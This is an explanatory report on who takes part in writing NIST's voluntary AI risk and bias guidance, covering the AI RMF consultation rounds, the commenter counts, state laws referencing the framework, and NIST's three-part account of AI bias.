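# Who has a say in US guidance on AI bias and risk: public participation at NIST before and after the policy changes of 2025

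## What is NIST, and what counts as taking part in its AI work?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement and standards agency, part of the Department of Commerce. Its staff calibrate instruments, maintain reference data and write technical guidance for fields such as construction and cybersecurity. They also write guidance on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), including what NIST calls harmful bias. This is a systematic skew in an AI system, its data or its use that harms particular people or groups. For example, a hiring tool might keep ranking older applicants too low.

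NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, and the agency describes the writing process as open to industry, researchers, civil society and the public. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise its main AI document. Whether an outsider can affect the result depends on what Congress lets NIST do and on what "taking part" means in practice.

### An agency that cannot compel

Congress gave NIST its AI duties in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. NIST is to advance collaborative frameworks and standards for AI, support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying it, support technical standards for trustworthy systems, and support standards and guidelines for testing training data and applications for bias. Because the work on bias testing is required by statute, only Congress can remove it from NIST's mission.

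The section says NIST may "support", "advance" and "participate", but it doesn't let the agency inspect a company, order a change to a product or impose a fine. Congress authorised spending of $64 million for 2021, rising to $93.7 million for 2025, but gave NIST no new power to make rules. An authorisation only sets a ceiling, and Congress must vote separately to provide the money. A company does not break a federal rule merely by ignoring NIST's AI guidance.

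Congress also gave NIST two years to work on "a voluntary risk management framework" and required it to collaborate with other public and private sector organisations, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. NIST could choose most of the partners and the method of collaboration. The framework had to supply common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias, and could not require anyone to use a specific product. For work on the framework, Congress referred to "organizations". The same section uses a broader phrase, "open to all stakeholders", to describe the processes for developing technical standards in which NIST must take part. Neither phrase explicitly gives individuals harmed by an AI system a right to a hearing.

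### The framework in brief

NIST published version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023, after about a year and a half of consultation. Its core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For example, an employer using a tool to screen job applications would govern by deciding who in the firm is responsible for the tool and under what policies. It would map by working out where the firm uses the tool and whom it could harm. It would measure by testing the tool, for instance by comparing error rates across groups of applicants, and manage by acting on the findings, up to withdrawing the tool. Governing applies across all of an organisation's AI work, while the other three functions can apply to a single system at a particular stage of its life.

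The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning that it does its job and keeps doing it. It should be safe, and it should be secure and resilient against attacks and failures. It should also be accountable and transparent, people should be able to understand how it works and what its outputs mean, and it should protect privacy. Fairness, which includes managing harmful bias, is the last of the seven, although the framework covers bias further elsewhere.

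NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) does not give auditors a pass mark. NIST designed it as a catalogue of outcomes and approaches from which organisations choose what suits them, so two firms can both claim to follow it and have done quite different things. A bipartisan House task force on AI concluded in 2024 that the framework sets a theoretical baseline and "is not a standards document", as quoted by FedScoop.

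### Why voluntary guidance carries weight

Some companies use the framework because they find it useful. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House Oversight Committee hearing that NIST's material contains "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow", News From The States reported. This is one executive's account, and it doesn't show how many firms do the same or how thoroughly.

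No general law yet requires federal agencies to use the AI RMF when they use or buy AI. In May 2026, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require agencies to use the framework when they use AI (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The framework has come closest to binding anyone through state law. Colorado was the standard example, but its law no longer rewards use of the AI RMF. According to a law firm's briefing, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the state's 2024 act would have let a business using AI for important decisions about consumers demonstrate "reasonable care" by running a risk management programme consistent with the AI RMF. Legislators repealed and rewrote the act before it took effect, and the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Its main duties start on 1 January 2027. The summary in the Colorado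 General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) covers technical documentation, notices to consumers, correction of wrong data and human review of adverse decisions, but does not mention NIST. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, counts the duty to run a risk management programme among the safety requirements that legislators removed.

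Texas now provides better examples. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since 1 September 2025, requires the state's Department of Information Resources to write an AI code of ethics whose guidance "aligns with" AI RMF 1.0. The department must also write minimum standards, "consistent with" the same document, for systems that make or influence decisions about a person's access to a government service. State agencies and local governments must adopt both, so a Texas city that uses AI to decide who gets a benefit has to follow rules based on NIST's voluntary text.

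The other Texas law, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, applies to private business. It prohibits certain uses of AI, and the state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for each violation that the offender cannot cure. MLex's legal news item *Texas Governor Abbott approves Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) gives its starting date as 1 January 2026. A defendant can escape liability if it discovered the violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The profile, a companion to the AI RMF, covers systems that produce text, images and other content.

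This protection is narrower than commentators sometimes suggest when they describe it as a general shield for companies that follow the AI RMF. The act names the profile rather than the main framework, and the company must have found the problem itself. The protection also covers little on bias, because the act prohibits only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact (a worse result for one group) is not enough by itself to prove intent.

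Texas legislators tied the public-sector law to version 1.0 of NIST's framework by name, but tied the defence for business in the other law to the "most recent version" of the profile. This difference matters while NIST revises its framework. On a plain reading, if NIST rewrites the profile, the terms of that defence change without a vote by the legislature, so anyone who persuades NIST to change the profile may in effect be changing Texas law.

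Rafal Fryc argues in *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, that frameworks like NIST's are becoming the baseline for reasonable conduct even where no AI statute exists. In negligence cases, courts ask what a careful company would have done, and the parties offer industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence. The argument is plausible, but the two negligence rulings Fryc quotes, one involving a South Carolina school district in 2000 and the other a cruise line in 2012, came more than a decade before the AI RMF. They show how a judge could use the framework, but not whether any judge has. Fryc also lists cases in which manufacturers that followed industry standards were still liable for punitive damages, for example because they knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people about it.

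### Six ways of taking part

If the text matters, access to the people writing it matters too. "Taking part" covers at least six activities, which differ in when they happen, who can join and who makes the final decision.

The first chance to take part is usually a request for information (RFI), a published notice in which an agency asks anyone to answer set questions in writing. NIST began work on the AI RMF with an RFI published on 29 July 2021 in the Federal Register (2021), the government's official journal. Answers were due three weeks later, on 19 August. People could respond through the government's comment website or by email, and they did not have to name an organisation. Most of the questions were about organisations' own practices, such as how they define trustworthy AI, which standards they use and how AI risk fits into their other risk management. One question covered inclusiveness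 and reducing harm to individuals and groups, and NIST accepted answers on any relevant topic. Still, a person with no organisation behind them would have been well placed to answer few of the listed questions.

In its notice, NIST listed its stakeholders as industry, civil society groups, academic institutions, researchers, standards developers and governments, including tribal and foreign ones, and noted that the list was not complete. People on whom AI is used could reply, but NIST did not list them.

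Commenting on a draft comes later, after NIST staff have chosen its scope and most of its wording. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a notice of 24 November, gave the public 90 days to comment on a draft about measuring how much AI increases what people can do. Earlier that month, NIST (2026) allowed 39 days for comments on a draft about attacks against machine-learning systems, written for those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern them. Recent NIST pages use "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones use "artificial intelligence" because President Trump replaced the term in an executive order of 29 September 2026, described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST is updating its communications to match.

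A workshop is a live event where participants can question NIST staff and hear one another's objections. A working group meets repeatedly, often over months, so its members can argue about successive versions of an idea, which a written comment does not allow. Attending regularly takes time, and people whose employers will pay for that time have an advantage.

An organisation can also sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a type of contract that Congress authorised NIST to make. Organisations join NIST's AI consortium by signing one. Signatories work on the research itself and do not have to wait for a draft to appear.

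Voting in a standards body takes place outside NIST. These bodies are usually private organisations whose members agree on technical standards by consensus. NIST sends people to take part and can argue for a text, but the members approve it.

Organisations can also make smaller contributions that extend the reach of the AI RMF without changing its wording. In a flyer, NIST (2025) invited them to translate the framework, write "crosswalks" that match its contents to other frameworks, and develop profiles that apply it to one use, such as hiring.

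NIST's account of its role in these exchanges is not quite consistent. On its programme page, the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, which runs much of the AI work, calls itself "a neutral convener of organizations with disparate views". On the same page, NIST says the laboratory is also to "serve as an active voice for industry" in AI standards. An agency can do both, but a civil society group in discussions with a company might reasonably ask whether NIST is there as a neutral convener or as a voice for industry.

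### A scale for influence

The number of routes does not show how much influence a participant has on any of them. Practitioners often judge that with a five-step scale from the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2), a professional body. Each step pairs a goal for the organiser with a promise to the public. In the version by IAP2 (2018), paraphrased, they are:

| Step | The organiser's goal | The promise to the public |
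| --- | --- | --- |
| Inform | Give people balanced information about the problem and the options | We will keep you informed |
| Consult | Get feedback on analysis, options or decisions | We will listen, acknowledge your concerns and report how your input influenced the decision |
| Involve | Work with people throughout, so that their concerns get consistent attention | Your concerns will show directly in the options, and we will report how your input influenced the decision |
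| Collaborate | Share every part of the decision, including the choice of solution | We will build your advice into the decision as far as possible |
| Empower | Leave the final decision to the public | We will carry out what you decide |

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) used this scale to compare government calls for comment on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia. IAP2 is now revising the scale and ran a survey on the proposed changes until 17 June (IAP2, 2026). A consultancy's blog post, *2026 IAP2 Spectrum updates* (JPW Communications, 2026), reports that a working group submitted its recommendations in late July. Under these recommendations, only informing people would no longer count as engagement.

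NIST's 2021 request for information belongs on the second step, "consult", because the agency wrote the questions, read the answers and decided for itself what went into the framework. An older edition of IAP2's scale lists public comment as a technique for that step. In the notice, NIST described a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process", which sounds more like the fourth step.

Even "consult" is slightly generous if NIST is judged against that level's promise as well as its goal. NIST undertook to consider and publish every relevant response that arrived on time and met its rules. But its terms for respondents did not commit it to telling them how their answers had influenced the framework, the part of the promise that would let an outsider find out whether responding had been worthwhile.

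The scale also doesn't show who is allowed to take part. Anyone with an email address could answer the 2021 notice. Consortium members work much more closely with NIST, but only organisations able to sign a research contract can join.

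## How did NIST consult on its AI risk guidance before 2025?

NIST wrote version 1.0 of the AI RMF over four rounds of written comment. In each round it published a document, gave the public six or seven weeks to reply, and drew on the replies to write the next one. It also held three workshops. The table combines the steps in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) with the deadlines set in each document.

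| Document | Published | Comments due | Workshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | 29 July 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 19–21 October 2021 |
| Concept paper | 13 December 2021 | 25 January 2022 | None |
| First draft | 17 March 2022 | 29 April 2022 | 29–31 March 2022 |
| Second draft | 18 August 2022 | 29 September 2022 | 18–19 October 2022 |
| Version 1.0 | 26 January 2023 | | |

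### From a list of questions to version 1.0

NIST first set a deadline of 19 August 2021 for responses, then extended it to 15 September in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), a notice published in the Federal Register on 24 August. The civil rights group Color Of Change and a team of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley both dated their submissions on the day of the new deadline, and theirs were among the more substantial contributions from outside industry. By 15 October NIST had counted 106 responses.

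Four days later NIST opened the first workshop, held online over three weekdays. The agenda (NIST, 2021) had nine panels, with moderators from Microsoft, Google, the Brookings Institution and Georgetown University, among others. At least one panellist, Michael Akinwumi of the National Fair Housing Alliance, came from a civil rights organisation. People who registered could put questions to NIST staff and chat with them on Slack during the breaks. NIST suggested that participants come from "government, industry, and academia with an understanding of AI concepts", but did not mention civil society, which it had listed among its stakeholders in July.

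NIST's eight-page *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) set out the four functions and asked whether the agency was on the right track. It named three primary audiences: people who design AI systems, people who deploy them, and people who evaluate or govern them. A fourth audience, people whom AI might harm, would be "a key motivating factor". NIST therefore expected the first three groups to use the framework and the fourth to be their reason for using it. But the agency also said that all stakeholders should be able to contribute to the text and comment on it.

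The two drafts differed from the concept paper and from each other. NIST had planned "implementation tiers", which would let an organisation grade how adequate its own risk management was. Staff left them out of the first draft, said they might restore them if stakeholders found them useful, and never did. The first draft divided the qualities of trustworthy AI into technical characteristics, socio-technical characteristics and guiding principles, but NIST dropped that division from the second draft. In the concept paper, NIST listed Govern last among the functions and defended that placement. Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reported that Govern was at the core of the whole approach by the launch.

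The timing of the workshops also affected whether participants could use what they heard there in written comments. The second workshop took place twelve days after the first draft came out, and participants then had four weeks to comment in writing. The third took place nearly three weeks after written comments on the second draft had closed, too late for participants to include anything they learned from each other. NIST released the finished framework about fourteen weeks after the third workshop.

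### Who sent comments

NIST said it had heard from more than 240 organisations by the time it finished the AI Risk Management Framework. It also posted the comments, so readers can see who wrote in. The counts below come from sorting the entries in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), its *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, and the list that NIST (2024) posted for its later draft on generative AI.

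| Kind of commenter | First draft, 2022 | Second draft, 2022 | Generative AI draft, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | 28 | 26 | 30 |
| Trade associations | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Individuals | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Universities and research institutes | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Government bodies | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Professional, technical and standards groups | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Civil rights, digital rights and community groups | 0 | 4 | 4 |
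| Think tanks and other non-profits | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Total entries | 90 | 76 | 82 |

These figures are rough. Entries are sorted by name, a few organisations could fit in two rows, and some of the individuals surely work for companies or agencies. One committee of the Association for Computing Machinery appears twice on the first list. Companies and their trade associations supplied about half of the entries each time (47%, 50% and 51%), and moving a handful of entries would not change that. If anything, these shares understate business participation, since one trade association can write for hundreds of firms.

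No civil rights group is named among the commenters on the first draft. Four civil rights or digital rights organisations are named among those on the second: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, EPIC and the Innocence Project. Color Of Change, which had answered the request for information, is on neither list.

Business groups also came back more often. Eleven of the twelve trade associations that commented on the second draft had already commented on the first, compared with three of the 20 individuals. Repeat commenters have an advantage in a drafting process like NIST's because they can see whether staff took up their last suggestion, and object if a later draft undoes it. The Berkeley team and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies, both commented in all four rounds.

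### What they asked for

*Comments of Color Of Change* (Rejouis, 2021) described decisions that algorithms were already getting wrong for Black people in housing, education, health care and hiring. The clearest case is that of Jordan Crowley, a kidney patient with one Black grandparent and three white ones. In the United States, a patient becomes eligible for a transplant when an estimate of kidney function falls below 20, and the formula for that estimate took race into account. Doctors entered Crowley as Black, and the result was 21. If they had entered white, it would have been 17, low enough to qualify.

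Rejouis argued from cases like this that firms have to look for bias before they deploy a system, because the people it affects seldom know that an algorithm was involved, let alone that it was biased. Letting a human override the system was not enough, Rejouis argued, because people often fail to do so. Everyone who develops, sells or uses a system should share responsibility for it. The developer of a hiring tool would test it for bias, the vendor would test it again independently, and the employer would compare the applicants who got interviews with those who applied. Rejouis also called on firms to suspend any AI they found to discriminate until they had removed the bias, and on NIST to condemn firms that refused independent evaluation.

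Some of this was beyond the reach of voluntary guidance, but NIST's drafts included weaker versions of the other points. In the first draft, NIST suggested that, ideally, an independent third party or experts who had not built the system should judge whether its benefits outweighed its risks. In the second draft, quoted in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), NIST said that where severe harm was occurring, an organisation should safely stop building and using the system until it had reduced the risks enough. NIST kept this rule in version 1.0 with small changes. However, the rule does not single out discrimination, and it lets the firm decide when harm is severe enough to stop.

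In UC Berkeley's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), six researchers asked NIST to cover threats to democracy, security, human rights and people's wellbeing, as well as global catastrophic risks. They meant events on the scale of millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses, whether from accidents, misuse or unintended side effects. They argued that NIST should not leave long-term risks for a second edition, because AI systems can spread quickly and the choices organisations make now about managing risk affect how bad later risks become. They also wanted protection for whistleblowers, independent audits, and a way for people to complain and obtain redress.

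NIST quickly took up the point about catastrophic risk. Three months later, its concept paper mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to align increasingly powerful AI systems. The second draft listed catastrophic risk among the reasons to stop work on a system.

Technology companies were more concerned with how the framework would fit with other documents. If two frameworks conflict, a firm that sells in many countries has two sets of paperwork to complete. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, welcomed the direction of the second draft but wanted closer alignment with international standards. It also proposed a fifth function, "respond". Amazon Web Services submitted a ready-made section on how the framework related to the work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It argued that NIST's framework and a forthcoming ISO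 standard on AI risk were both based on ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, and that someone who read only NIST's text might not know the other existed.

Neither got quite what it proposed. Version 1.0 has four functions, with responses to risk under "manage", and no section on ISO. But NIST published separate crosswalks at the same time, comparing the framework with others, including the ISO standard that Amazon had named.

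The most ambitious request about participation came from the ACLU. In *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), it praised NIST for acting on earlier feedback, then asked that communities affected by AI help make decisions about it as well as being heard. On the IAP2 scale, that would be a move from "consult" towards "collaborate" or "empower", but NIST stayed at "consult". In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the final text of the framework's four functions, "affected communities are consulted in support of assessments as necessary", and what is necessary depends on the risk tolerance of the organisation using the framework.

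Some of the requests from business could have come from an advocacy group, including several of the margin notes on the first draft from Avanade (2022), a consulting company. NIST wanted firms to include AI in their general risk management programmes. Avanade's reviewer, Chris McClean, objected that these programmes focus on risks to the firm, so a manager comparing all the risks would tend to spend money on protecting the business before protecting users or the public. McClean also pointed out that many people affected by AI never use it, such as a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, and asked NIST for wording that included them.

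### Two requests from Berkeley, followed to the end

NIST adopted one of the Berkeley team's requests and turned down another. Three people signed both submissions, so the different outcomes probably had little to do with who made the requests.

The first request was about who should look for risks. In September 2021 UC Berkeley recommended a team that was "diverse, multidisciplinary, representing multiple departments of the organization", along with a similarly diverse set of outside stakeholders. In December NIST wrote that the job belonged to a team "sufficiently diverse and multidisciplinary, representing multiple departments of the organization", which would "ideally" include outside stakeholders. The wording is so similar that someone at NIST very probably consulted the submission while writing.

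The final text gave outsiders a smaller role than the first draft. In Avanade's annotated copy of that draft, a line under "govern" referred to a diverse team "including internal and external personnel". A passage about all four functions said more loosely that organisations should reflect diverse perspectives, "potentially including the views of stakeholders from outside the organization". Version 1.0 kept this looser idea. It also kept the diverse team, and specified that diversity covers demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds, but it removed the reference to external personnel. An organisation can therefore follow the final text with a diverse team made up entirely of its own employees. Berkeley had asked for outsiders to be among those identifying the risks.

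The second request concerned which risks an organisation has to deal with. NIST's first draft expected firms to plan responses to "enumerated risks", meaning every risk on their list. The second draft narrowed this to "the most significant risks" and narrowed a line on measurement in the same way. In September 2022, UC Berkeley researchers asked NIST to restore the broader scope with the words "identified risks". They argued that some lesser risks are cheap to fix, and that an organisation should decide what to do about each risk it has found, even if it decides to accept the risk. For example, if a hiring tool makes a modest error that affects a small group of applicants, the employer would have to choose a response under the first draft but could skip that decision under the second if it had bigger problems.

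NIST did not restore the broader scope for responses. Version 1.0 keeps the same limit in different words, with firms planning responses to the risks "deemed high priority". NIST partly restored the broader scope for measurement. Firms should start with the most significant risks and document any they will not or cannot measure.

The shared phrase about departments is good evidence that NIST staff read the 2021 submission and used it. NIST also seems to have adopted a smaller correction from the Berkeley team. The second draft included the phrase "deployed product is demonstrated to be safe", which the team noted could imply testing only after release. They suggested "the product to be deployed", and NIST wrote "the AI system to be deployed" in the final text.

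But matching words can't show that a comment changed what NIST wrote. Others may have asked for the same thing, as happened with environmental harm. The Berkeley team raised it in 2021, Avanade's reviewer raised it in April 2022, and NIST added it to the examples of harm that August. Any division of credit between them would be a guess, and NIST staff may have planned the addition anyway.

The refusal is even harder to interpret because NIST gave no public reason for keeping the narrower scope. Companies may have complained that planning for every listed risk was unworkable, and NIST may have narrowed the scope between drafts in response. Staff may also have thought that small firms would give up on a longer task. In any case, two requests from a well-connected university team are weak evidence of how likely NIST was to act on a comment from an individual who wrote once.

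### Generative AI, 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT appeared between the second draft and version 1.0, and NIST soon needed guidance on systems like it. Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had already recommended a separate profile for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build on. Their *Response to NIST AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* gave the text generator GPT-3 as an example and warned that many products could fail in the same way at once if they shared one underlying model.

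In June 2023 NIST set up a public working group on generative AI, which anyone could volunteer to join. Members worked in a shared online space on four subjects: governance, testing before release, disclosing incidents, and content provenance, which means tracing where a text or picture came from. NIST later put the membership at more than 2,500. Far more people joined than ever sent written comments on the AI RMF, and members could reply to one another. But the membership figure does not show how many contributed regularly or where they worked, and NIST staff still wrote the guidance.

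President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, directed NIST to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST (2023) published a request for information on it that December, with replies due in early February. The eventual profile fits Cambridge's recommendation well, but it came two and a half years later. A famous product and Biden's order came in between, and those two are probably enough to explain why the profile exists.

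On 29 April 2024 NIST posted a draft of the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), with comments due on 2 June, 34 days later. The comment period was shorter than the roughly six weeks given for each AI RMF draft, and people had four documents to read. The other three in the notice (NIST, 2024) covered secure software development for generative AI, technical ways to reduce risks from synthetic content, and a plan for work on international AI standards. Even SIIA (2024), a trade association with nearly 400 member companies, focused its comments on two of the four.

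The mix of commenters differed from 2022. Eight of the 82 entries came from groups concerned mainly with the safety of advanced AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Half as many individuals commented as on the first AI RMF draft. Two fair-lending and housing organisations, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, sent a joint submission. Queer in AI, a community organisation, also commented, as did Tennessee's attorney general on behalf of that state and 13 others.

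NIST published the final profile in July 2024, with 12 risks and a little over 200 suggested actions, down from more than 400 in the draft. The comment round probably explains such a large cut in under two months, although it is not clear from the posted comments alone which of them persuaded NIST.

### What people said about the process

In the first round, Englander and Wang (2021) told NIST that it needed to be "proactively reaching out" to relevant researchers, especially those working on AI safety and on assured autonomy, the engineering of autonomous systems that people can rely on. A notice in the Federal Register reaches people who already read the Register. If it missed some specialists, it was presumably even less likely to reach someone turned down by a hiring tool.

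NIST sought views directly from companies, government bodies, academics and non-profits that represent civil society and consumers, according to its page on public engagement, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Staff at the Urban Institute, a think tank, had a listening session with NIST about the concept paper. The institute's *Comments on NIST Initial Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2022) later said that the first draft had dealt well with many of the points they raised. Such meetings help people who would never answer a public notice, but they leave less of a public record than posted comments, so outsiders can't easily tell who else had one.

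The work was unpaid and substantial. The Berkeley team's first submission ran to more than 25 pages, and the team made three more submissions after it. A company can treat this work as part of an employee's job, but at a small charity it competes with the staff's other work. That may be part of the reason Color Of Change does not reappear after 2021, though the group may have had other priorities.

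Some of the language was also an obstacle, although NIST had promised plain wording that people outside AI could follow. The second draft contained the phrase "Safety metrics implicate system reliability and robustness", which UC Berkeley called unclear and confusing. Berkeley's team included doctoral-level AI researchers, so a group without that expertise, such as a tenants' association, would have had little chance of understanding it. NIST changed "implicate" to "reflect" in the final version.

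Consulting online made it easier for some people to take part and harder for others. Nobody had to travel to Maryland for the first two workshops, and NIST's *Initial Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), an email bulletin, directed subscribers to recordings of the second. In the original request for information, NIST offered other formats to people who needed them. But people without a good connection, or whose jobs didn't allow three afternoons at a screen, had fewer ways to take part. NIST also warned that it would post comments without edits. Anyone who wanted to describe being refused treatment or a loan had to do so in public, or leave their name off, as at least two commenters on the first draft did.

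The complaint most relevant to public influence is that NIST seldom explained how it used the comments it received. It published the comments, a summary of the first round and each new draft, but no list showing what it had done with each suggestion and why. A federal agency that issues a binding rule generally has to respond to significant comments, but NIST had no such duty because its guidance was voluntary. In 2022 UC Berkeley made the modest request that NIST respond to people who submitted material for the Playbook, a companion document of suggested actions, and let them revise and resubmit it. Commenters on the framework itself had to compare drafts to work out what NIST had done with their suggestions.

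NIST tells its critics that the process was open at every stage and that it "has considered all suggestions". It says the responses it received shaped the framework and the Playbook "each step of the way". Changes to the text support much of this, as do the reactions of groups that wanted different things. ITI was pleased that the second draft included some of its earlier feedback. EPIC (2022) credited NIST with covering more kinds of harm, including risks to racial equity, and with bringing more diverse voices into AI development, but urged it to put more weight on meaningful accountability.

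Business support for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework continued after its release. In *C_TEC Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2021), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, commended NIST for bringing stakeholders together. In *240202 Comments RFI Artificial Intelligence NIST* (2024), a year after the release, it told NIST that the business community regarded the framework as an essential step. NIST can fairly count this support as a success for open drafting, because the framework is voluntary and protects people only if companies use it.

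A less flattering explanation is that companies like guidance that lets them choose what to follow. The two explanations could both be true. The advocacy groups' praise is in one way better evidence, because they had asked for firmer duties than NIST was able or willing to write and still thought the second draft was an improvement. However, they were praising an unfinished text, and they made further requests. NIST said it would revise version 1.0 once people had several years' experience using it.

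## How does NIST define AI bias, and whom does its guidance say to involve?

NIST's fullest account of AI bias is Special Publication 1270 (SP 1270), *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). NIST released it in March 2022, two days before the first draft of the AI RMF. SP 1270 starts from the statistical meaning of bias, an error that leans consistently one way. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, while one that reads a little high one day and a little low the next has random error, which averages out.

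According to the paper, this definition is too narrow to describe the risks of AI, and some bias is harmless or even useful, such as an online shop's recommendations leaning towards what a customer already likes. The paper addresses harmful bias, which is different from "ideological bias", the administration's term since 2025 for political or social agendas in AI outputs.

### Three kinds of bias

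NIST sorts AI bias into three kinds: systemic, statistical and computational, and human.

Systemic bias arises when institutions' rules and habits favour some social groups over others. Nobody has to intend this, since most staff may just be following existing rules. The bias enters an AI system through the records institutions keep and their decisions about what to build. For example, a tool might predict patients' health care needs from the past cost of their care. African Americans have often had less access to care, so their past costs are lower and the tool badly underestimates their needs.

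Statistical and computational bias arises when the data do not represent the people the system will be used on, or when the calculations distort the data. For example, an online questionnaire reaches only people who are online. Developers also have to decide how to handle outliers and missing values. Records for marginalised groups may have more gaps, so deleting incomplete records can shrink those groups further in the data. A model that is too simple for a varied population can fit the majority and make errors about everyone else.

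Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, often caused by mental shortcuts that work well most of the time. It can arise when someone labels training data according to their own perceptions, when a team looks mainly for evidence that its model works, or when an official defers to a score because it looks objective. Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of these biases does not control them.

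One system can have all three kinds of bias. In the health care example, unequal access to care is systemic bias, and using cost as a stand-in for need is a computational choice that carries that bias into the results. A doctor who trusted the score over the patient's account would add human bias. NIST kept these three categories in version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

### Why NIST treats bias as a social problem too

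NIST calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that their effects depend partly on the people and organisations around the software. SP 1270 describes an advertising campaign for careers in science and technology that was meant to reach women in particular, but over 20% more men than women saw the advertisement. Advertisers pay more to reach women because women make more of the decisions about household purchases. The algorithm was designed to minimise cost, so it showed the advertisement to more men. Anyone inspecting the code would probably have found only an instruction to minimise cost, and would have needed to know something about the advertising market to predict the result.

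Some purely technical remedies fail for similar reasons. Even if a developer deletes race from the data, a model can often infer it from a postcode. A system that is equally accurate on average for disabled and non-disabled people may still reject a disabled applicant who could do the job with an adjustment. Color Of Change had already argued that a human override was not enough, and Schwartz and colleagues add that reviewers may use the system's apparent objectivity to justify their own prejudices.

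Schwartz and colleagues argue that developers should reject pseudoscientific systems instead of trying to remove the bias from them. For example, German journalists tested a hiring tool that claimed to assess personality from video, and found that candidates scored higher if they wore glasses or had a bookshelf behind them.

The broader definition makes bias harder to measure. A statistician can calculate the difference between two error rates, but no comparable calculation exists for an institution's habits, and NIST acknowledges that methods for measuring social factors are still emerging. It also says that no AI system can have zero risk of bias and that none of its recommended practices will eliminate the problem. SP 1270 is therefore more useful for identifying possible sources of bias than for judging whether a firm has searched thoroughly enough.

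### From the 2021 draft to the final text

NIST staff began in 2020 by reviewing 313 articles, books, reports and news stories, and held an online workshop that August. The following June, Schwartz, Down and colleagues (2021) published a draft, *A Proposal for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. They divided the life of an AI system into three stages (pre-design, design and development, and deployment) and defined several dozen biases in alphabetical order, but did not yet group them into three kinds.

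NIST first set a deadline of 5 August 2021 for comments, then extended it to 10 September. This gave people 81 days, nearly twice as long as NIST later gave for either draft of the AI RMF. But the new deadline fell only five days before the one for the request for information on the AI RMF, so a small organisation that wanted to answer both had little time between them.

Elham Tabassi, who co-wrote the draft, said NIST wanted to hear from psychologists, sociologists, legal experts and "people from marginalized communities". NIST asked them to fill in an Excel template and email it back. This format suits someone who reviews technical standards for a living much better than someone denied an apartment because of an algorithm. Several advocacy groups sent letters instead.

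Many of the letters objected to the draft's technical emphasis. The *Comment of 20 Civil Rights and Community-Based Organizations* (2021) called NIST's focus on fixing the algorithm "unhelpful and dangerously idealistic", because technical safeguards could never fully remove the risk of bias. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2021), a digital rights group, opened with a comment on the draft's "context-agnostic approach", citing passages where NIST proposed to manage bias across all settings instead of one use at a time. Cynthia Khoo of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology warned that if NIST seemed to endorse mainly technical solutions, vendors and users could stay ignorant of the settings in which their tools would operate. Bellassai (2022), in *Tech alone can't fix AI's bias problem, NIST reports*, quotes Khoo's letter and says the most prominent theme of the comments was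 the neglect of social context.

NIST's draft recommended involving end users, practitioners, subject experts, and professionals from law and social science. The ACLU (2021) replied that the end user is often not the person the system affects. When a child welfare agency uses software to screen reports of abuse, the end user is an agency employee, but the person affected is a parent who could lose a child. When a court uses a risk score, the end user may be the judge, but it is the defendant who may go to jail. The ACLU asked NIST to name affected people as key stakeholders at every stage, including the decision whether to adopt a tool. It also objected that the draft's contributors were mainly people who create AI systems and included no one from the communities those systems would affect.

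Other commenters, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), were more favourable or had narrower concerns. The Partnership on Employment & Accessible Technology (PEAT, 2021) sent general comments and suggested edits to particular lines.

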